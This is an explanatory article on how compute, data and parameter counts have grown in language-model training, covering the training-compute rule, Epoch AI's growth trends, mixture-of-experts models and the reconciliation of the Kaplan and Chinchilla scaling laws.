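# Compute and data scaling in large language models, and how it changed their training

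## How were neural networks trained when datasets held thousands of images?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The term has broadened over the years, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses it for any large model of the same basic design that processes language, computer code, images or commands to software tools.

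Scaling means making a neural network larger, training it on more data and using more computation to train it. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), the number of tokens of training text, and compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The network that won the best-known image recognition contest in 2012 had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs. In 2024 Meta released a language model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly 80 million times as much arithmetic as training the 2012 network. Most of the vocabulary comes from work at the older, smaller scale, where it is easier to follow.

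### A network and one step of training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Take a small one that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey picture of 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 numbers. In the middle sit 300 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a parameter of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Ten output units, one per digit, do the same with the 300 middle values, and the largest output is the network's answer. That comes to 784 × 300 + 300 × 10, or about 238,000 parameters. Nobody picks their values by hand. They start as small random numbers, and training changes them in steps:

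1. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network. This is the forward pass.
2. It compares the outputs with the correct answers and reduces the difference to a single number, the loss. Lower is better.
3. It works backwards through the network and calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. This is the backward pass.
4. It moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

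Then it takes the next batch. One full pass over the training dataset is an epoch.

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so it can reach a low loss on them and still do poorly on new ones. Researchers call this overfitting, and they detect it by testing the network on data held out of training.

### Datasets that people labelled

Holding data out properly takes some care, as the best-known digit dataset shows. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits came from two collections made by NIST, the US standards institute, which had intended one for training and the other for testing. Census Bureau employees wrote the first and high-school students wrote the second, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. A test on that split would have measured the difference between the two groups'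 handwriting as well as the network's skill. So LeCun and colleagues drew half of each set from each collection and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets. On the new test set, a 300-unit network like the one above got 4.7% of digits wrong. A convolutional network, which slides the same small group of parameters across the whole picture, got 0.95% wrong.

Photographs of objects were harder to obtain. In September 2003, Li, Andreetto and Ranzato collected pictures in 101 categories, with about 50 pictures in most of them (*Caltech 101*, 2022). They also traced the outline of each object with a mouse. The collection has 9,146 images, according to *The CALTECH101 dataset*.

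A dataset becomes too large for a small group of annotators to label by hand somewhere between ten thousand images and a million. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that in 2010 the established PASCAL VOC contest had 19,737 images in 20 categories, while their new contest had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. They collected candidate images by searching several image search engines for each category name, variations on it ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform were then shown the candidate images with a definition of the category and voted on whether each image matched it. The number of votes varied by category, because people agree much faster on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat.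 When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images themselves, they found 5 errors.

People also chose the categories, and the selection was a bit odd. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 categories but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The textbook says the reasons for the selection are not entirely clear, but Russakovsky and colleagues explain some of them. They drew the first year's categories at random and removed the obscure ones, and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. A network trained on these labels therefore gets a lot of practice at telling dog breeds apart.

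The 2012 contest made neural networks the standard method in computer vision. Until then, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper on the winning entry, most vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision system carefully by hand. The winners, a team at the University of Toronto, left nearly all of that to training. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters in eight layers. It went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times, in batches of 128, which took five to six days on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. By that measure the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up 26.2%. (The 15.3% comes from averaging seven networks. A single one scored 18.2%.)

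AlexNet was still short of data, as a calculation in the paper shows. Picking one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to fit 60 million parameters. The team cut random patches out of each picture and mirrored them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to each other. They also switched off half of the units at random in two of the layers during training, so that no unit could rely on any particular other unit. Without these measures, the network overfitted badly.

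A person could look through datasets of this size. At one second per image, MNIST's training set would take about 17 hours and the ImageNet contest's about 15 days without breaks. Reading Meta's 15.6 trillion training tokens at five per second would take about 99,000 years.

### From labels to the next token

Training a language model follows the same four steps. Nobody has to label the text, though, because the correct output at each position is the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used a dataset of 20.3 million web documents. Its 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The team held out 660 million tokens from training.

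A language model's loss is higher when the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of each of these probabilities and averaging the results. Here is the calculation for the sentence "The kettle boiled over." with invented probabilities for two models.

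| Text so far | Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: surprise | Model B: probability | Model B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The kettle boiled | over | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The kettle boiled over | . | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | | **2.13** | | **1.44** |

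If model B gives every correct token in a sentence twice the probability that model A does, its loss is lower by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is impossible because human writing is not fully predictable. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

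This quantity is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. The Toronto team also minimised it to train AlexNet, with image labels in place of tokens. Raschka points out that it measures how well a model predicts, not how well it performs tasks, although he finds that the two still correlate surprisingly well.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the two usual stages of training a language model, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions or act like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. In part of it, the model learns to imitate example answers. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at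 a task and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

Each training step now processes far more data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million. At that batch size, GPT-3's training comes to about 94,000 steps, compared with about 840,000 for AlexNet. GPT-3 also repeated its data much less. It was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and on less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, while AlexNet was trained on its whole dataset 90 times.

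### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (For some older systems, which worked in whole numbers, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a large database of AI models, counts integer operations instead.) For language models there is a handy rule, which goes back to Kaplan and colleagues:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

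The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass calculates the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters and with respect to the values passed between layers. Each set of derivatives takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter.

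For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues use the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters:

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

For Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result matches the figure that the Llama Team published.

The rule leaves out some computation, mainly part of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. The amount of computation in that part depends on the length of the text as well as on the parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the missing part is only about 1.4% of the total for GPT-3, which handled 2,048 tokens at a time, but this share grows with longer texts.

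Two newer kinds of training need a small change to the rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters, the active ones, process a given token, and only those count. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would make the estimate about thirty times too high. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must generate its attempts before training on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) replaces the 6 with an 8 (two for generating, six for training), or with a 10 if a second model also processes each attempt for reference.

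AlexNet needs a separate estimate, because the rule fails badly for it. Taking images in place of tokens, 6 × 60 million parameters × 1.2 million images × 90 epochs gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is too low by a factor of about twelve. A convolutional network uses the same parameters over and over at different places in the picture, whereas a language model of GPT-3's type uses each one about once per token. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how much compute well-known AI systems had used, counts the operations directly and arrives at 4.7 × 10¹⁷. As a check, it also multiplies the speed of the two graphics cards by the five and a half days they ran, assuming that they did useful work a third of the time. That gives 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is plenty for a comparison like this one:

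| Model | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 1.2 million labelled images, about 90 epochs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 670,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 80 million |

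## How fast have parameters, data and compute grown?

The compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5× a year, because chips have become cheaper relative to their speed. Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023.

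Training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, measured by a trend line through the five largest models at each date. The largest single training run has grown less, because GPT-3 was far ahead of most other language models in 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, or growth of 4.2× a year.

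Growth was faster while language models were still small. In an analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models had grown about 9.5× a year since 2017. Growth for the ten largest slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Growth for those systems had slowed around 2018. One possible reason is that researchers had until then used only a small part of the computing power available to them and could grow quickly by using more of it, but needed large clusters of their own beyond about 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

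### Estimating what companies do not publish

OpenAI did not publish the number of parameters or training tokens for GPT-4, its 2023 model. In such cases Epoch AI has to estimate, and its method depends on what has leaked or can be guessed.

If the model's design and the amount of data are known, it counts the operations, much as the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens does. If only the hardware is known, it works from the chips and the running time, as OpenAI did to check its AlexNet figure, and assumes that large training runs achieve about 30–50% of the chips' top speed. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has enough detail to try this. It describes a Korean model that its developers planned around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 30% of top speed the budget is:

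512 chips × 70 days × 86,400 seconds × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 50% it would be 3.5 × 10²⁴. The chip is also twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the number format could put the estimate off by another factor of two.

Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores when even the hardware is undisclosed. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. The estimate will be too high if the company has unusually good data or training methods, because its model will reach the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

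Epoch AI's estimates of training compute have wide error bands. It sorts them into three grades, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4's estimate, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the least certain grade because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, its interval runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's.

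The trend is much less uncertain than the individual estimates. Its 90% interval is 4× to 6× a year, because many of the individual errors cancel out. They would not cancel if the estimates drifted in one direction over the years. Epoch AI also extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4–5× a year and got 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date. This agrees with its estimate for GPT-4, but I think it is a weak test because that estimate could itself be off by a factor of 31.

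### Parameters rose, stalled and rose again

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on an American model, give both parameter and token counts, which makes the models easier to compare. For GPT-2's training data, OpenAI published only the size of the text, 40 gigabytes, which is roughly 10 billion tokens. It did not publish the number of epochs.

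| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | all | about 10 billion | about 7 | about 7 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | all | 780 billion | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
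| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, parameters grew 117-fold and training tokens about 30-fold. At the time, research by Kaplan and colleagues suggested that most additional compute should go into larger models. Competition to build larger models led to Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

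Parameter counts then stopped growing for a while. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher and used about the same training compute. Chinchilla performed better because it was trained on more tokens. The largest models of the day were therefore too large for their training data, according to what became known as the compute-optimal rule. Large models are also expensive to use. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore be cheaper overall, even if it costs more to train.

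Training compute grew about 120-fold from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, with tokens accounting for a factor of 52 and parameters for only 2.3. Parameter growth stalled in published figures, but OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing parameter counts for their largest models by 2023.

### Total and active parameters

Parameter counts started to rise again with mixture-of-experts models. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that these models replace one large block in a layer with several separate sub-networks, called experts, and use a small gating function to send each token to a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. The total is lower than the 56 billion its name suggests because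 the experts share the rest of the network. These figures imply that each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters, summed over the layers, and that every token uses about 1.7 billion shared parameters.

Google researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. The design has since become standard for large open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and the experts have become smaller and more numerous. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), when a model has a few large experts, they tend to learn the same common skills, and the model can combine their knowledge only in large blocks. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts in a layer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model that uses 16 out of 896 experts, which allows about 7 × 10³³ combinations.

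Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is also the largest open-weight model here. The next largest is V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 is about the same size.

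| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

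"A trillion-parameter model" is therefore an ambiguous description. Active parameters determine the arithmetic per token. Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but by the usual rule its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirteenth as much. Even Kimi K3 has only about a quarter as many active parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because the next token might use any expert. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, but they still take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot AI recommends running the model on at least 64 chips.

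The ratio of training data to model size also depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Kimi K2 was trained on 16 tokens per total parameter, or 480 per active parameter. Comparing either figure with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is risky because Chinchilla was a dense model.

Neither count measures ability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares a newer base model, which has at most 16 billion active parameters, to V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the smaller model was about as good overall and predicted held-out text better. Its training data was more diverse and included more than text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

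### More chips, better chips and longer runs

AlexNet's training took two graphics cards and less than six days. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 chips, each of them far faster. To find out how much each kind of growth contributes, Epoch AI took 63 models that had been among the ten largest by compute at their release, from 2018 onwards, and fitted a separate trend to each factor:

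| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 14× | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 8× | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 6× | about 27% |

Since the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for these models, because some models' records lack one or more of the factors. The 5× trend also measures something slightly different, since it covers only language models since 2020.

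Part of the gain in chip speed comes from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Better use of the chips may have helped too. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend, about 1.1× a year, in the share of their chips' top speed that training runs achieve, but it had figures for only 22 models and left this trend out of the split.

### Why runs beyond about nine months do not pay

Of the three factors, the length of the run has the clearest limit. A company that starts training today commits to today's chips and methods, but if it waits, it can get more out of each day of training. Epoch AI assumes that each year, better algorithms make the same compute go three times as far and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar, for a combined gain of about 4.05 times a year.

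Suppose that the budget and the finishing date are fixed, and that the run lasts *d* years. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods, so the useful training it delivers is proportional to:

*d* × 4.05^(−*d*)

This is largest when *d* is 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months to allow for uncertainty in the assumptions.

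The limit is soft. By the same formula, a 12-month run delivers 94% as much as the best possible run, about the same as a 6-month run that starts half a year later. A two-year run delivers 46%. Epoch AI also thinks a company could add new chips mid-run with some engineering effort. Even if that entirely removed the penalty for old chips, the best length would rise only to about 11 months, because most of the penalty for long runs comes from outdated algorithms.

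Companies may not reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* criticizes an earlier version of the calculation for assuming that developers care only about getting the most compute for their money, when they also want to finish quickly. Its author was more than 95% confident that the calculation did not describe past decisions about run length, which is a good reason not to use it to predict how long a particular run will be. The criticism matters less when the calculation is used as an upper limit, since a company in a hurry would train for a shorter time.

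Training runs for the largest language models have grown about 1.4× longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

### Chips, power and money

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power of the chips used in each run. Since 2018, that computing power has grown about 2.4× a year through the use of more chips and faster chips (1.69 × 1.41). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares this with the computing power of the total stock of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown at almost the same rate, 2.3× a year. On those older figures, training compute outgrew the supply of chips almost entirely because runs became longer.

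The newer figures also suggest that training runs use a growing share of the supply of computing power. If training compute grows 5× a year and run length grows 1.4×, the computing power in use during a run must grow about 3.6×. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

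If the compute used in a training run grew 5× a year while the supply of chips grew 2.5×, the share of a year's supply that one run uses would double every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Companies still have room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, both faster than the supply of chips. But they need many chips to serve their users, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

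Companies can also gather more of their chips in one place. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. In September 2024 the record was equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and by November 2026 it had reached 1.5 million. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which leaves little time to add an unannounced site.

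The largest AI data centers each draw about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million US homes. In a study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading systems had both doubled every year. If that continues, the largest system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Money may run short before electricity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund any faster growth with borrowing, savings or outside investment. Individual training runs are also getting more expensive. At a growth rate of 3.5× a year, the cost of a run would rise from $300 million in 2025 to about $160 billion in 2030.

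Epoch AI expects its main trends to continue until 2030. If training compute instead grew only as fast as the chip supply, at 2.5× a year, it would increase about 100-fold over five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at 5× a year.

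## Why does loss fall predictably with scale?

A 100-fold increase in training compute lowers a language model's loss by about 21%, and a 3,000-fold increase by about 33%, according to a formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. With formulas of this kind, called scaling laws, a company can estimate the loss of an expensive training run from cheap ones and decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Researchers have since changed the formula and the advice on dividing compute, and they still disagree about why such laws hold.

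### A small exponent

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss on held-out text followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding the model back (∝ means "is proportional to"):

- loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)
- loss ∝ tokens^(−0.095)
- loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of −0.05, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by about 11% each time. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

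Because loss is a logarithm, an 11% reduction is a bigger improvement than it seems. A model with a loss of 3.0 gives the correct token a typical probability of 5%. Reducing the loss by 11% raises that probability to about 7%.

The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A wide 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a narrower 48-layer model of similar size.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens, and stop well before its loss levelled off. Developers largely did this. Gopher is 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

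### Three ways to find the best model size

DeepMind's Chinchilla came out of a much larger test of this advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute:

1. **Fixed sizes.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For each amount of compute, they then looked up which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute^0.50.
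2. **Fixed compute.** They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The small models lacked capacity and the large ones saw too little text, so a plot of loss against size had a valley. The bottom of the valley moved as compute^0.49.
3. **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best size from it. This gave compute^0.46.

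All three results mean that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should roughly triple.

The equation in the last method became known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable.
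- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants, for reasons explained below. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

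### Spending Gopher's compute again

Gopher's training took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The best ratio at that scale is about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N. Putting this into the rule that compute is about 6 × N × D gives:

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / (6 × 20)) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰

The best model therefore has about 69 billion parameters and is trained on 20 times as many tokens, or about 1.4 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens.

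The corrected formula shows where each model's loss comes from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| **Calculated loss** | **1.9996** | **1.9739** |

Limited training text adds far more to Gopher's loss than limited model size does. At the best split of compute between model size and training text, the two contributions are nearly equal, because moving compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss.

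The difference in total loss is only 0.026, though that is about a seventh of the part that scale can reduce. On tests it looked larger. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. It did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. (How a small change in loss turns into a change in abilities is a separate problem, taken up later.)

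The comparison is not entirely clean, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the algorithm that updates the parameters, the way text is cut into tokens and the mix of training data. These were also their only two comparable runs at that scale.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50. Although the difference amounted to hundreds of billions of parameters at GPT-3's scale, nobody fully explained it for two years.

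Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a short run would stop before the learning rate had come down.

This turned out to be a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. Here are their results on one of two datasets:

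| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | Best tokens per parameter, across compute budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Like Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88. They had lowered it with a correction for batch size.)

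The output layer turns a model's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it accounts for much of the arithmetic in a small model. Among the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving this layer out made the count of arithmetic operations about 10% too low for the larger ones and about 90% too low for the smallest.

The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for models of every size. The smallest models would have done best to finish training before it ended, so they needed extra text to get past it. This made small compute budgets seem to need many tokens, so the number of tokens needed seemed to grow only slowly as budgets increased.

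The batches of about 524,000 tokens were also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps. Once Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, the exponent matched Chinchilla's without learning-rate decay.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) give more weight to how the parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. By Pearce and Song's formula, the table makes up half of a model with 20 million parameters but only about 0.2% of one with 100 billion. When they removed the embedding parameters from the Chinchilla law and simulated models of the sizes in Kaplan's study, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.74 without the embedding parameters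 and 0.49 with them.

Both explanations concern small models. Computation and parameters that depend on the vocabulary make up a large share of the total in a model with a few million parameters, but very little in one with a few hundred billion. A fit that ignores them therefore curves the wrong way when extrapolated.

The two laws also predict different gains from more compute, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for the loss of an ideal predictor, which sets a floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the loss above this floor. For a model like Chinchilla, which is already close to the floor, that is only 2.7% of the total loss, compared with 11% under the older law.

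### An optimiser that stopped too early

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gave a different result from their other two methods. It implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs this way and excluded five as outliers. Their new fit gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

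The original mistake was in the program that searched for the best constants. It averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. That made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed. The published constants were also rounded too much. Writing 0.28 for an exponent of 0.2849 changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

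The paper reported a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for the size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the paper used fewer than 500.

Further checks have supported the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts published for the Chinchilla models differed by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by their published designs. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time.

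They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, similar to what happened when Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table.

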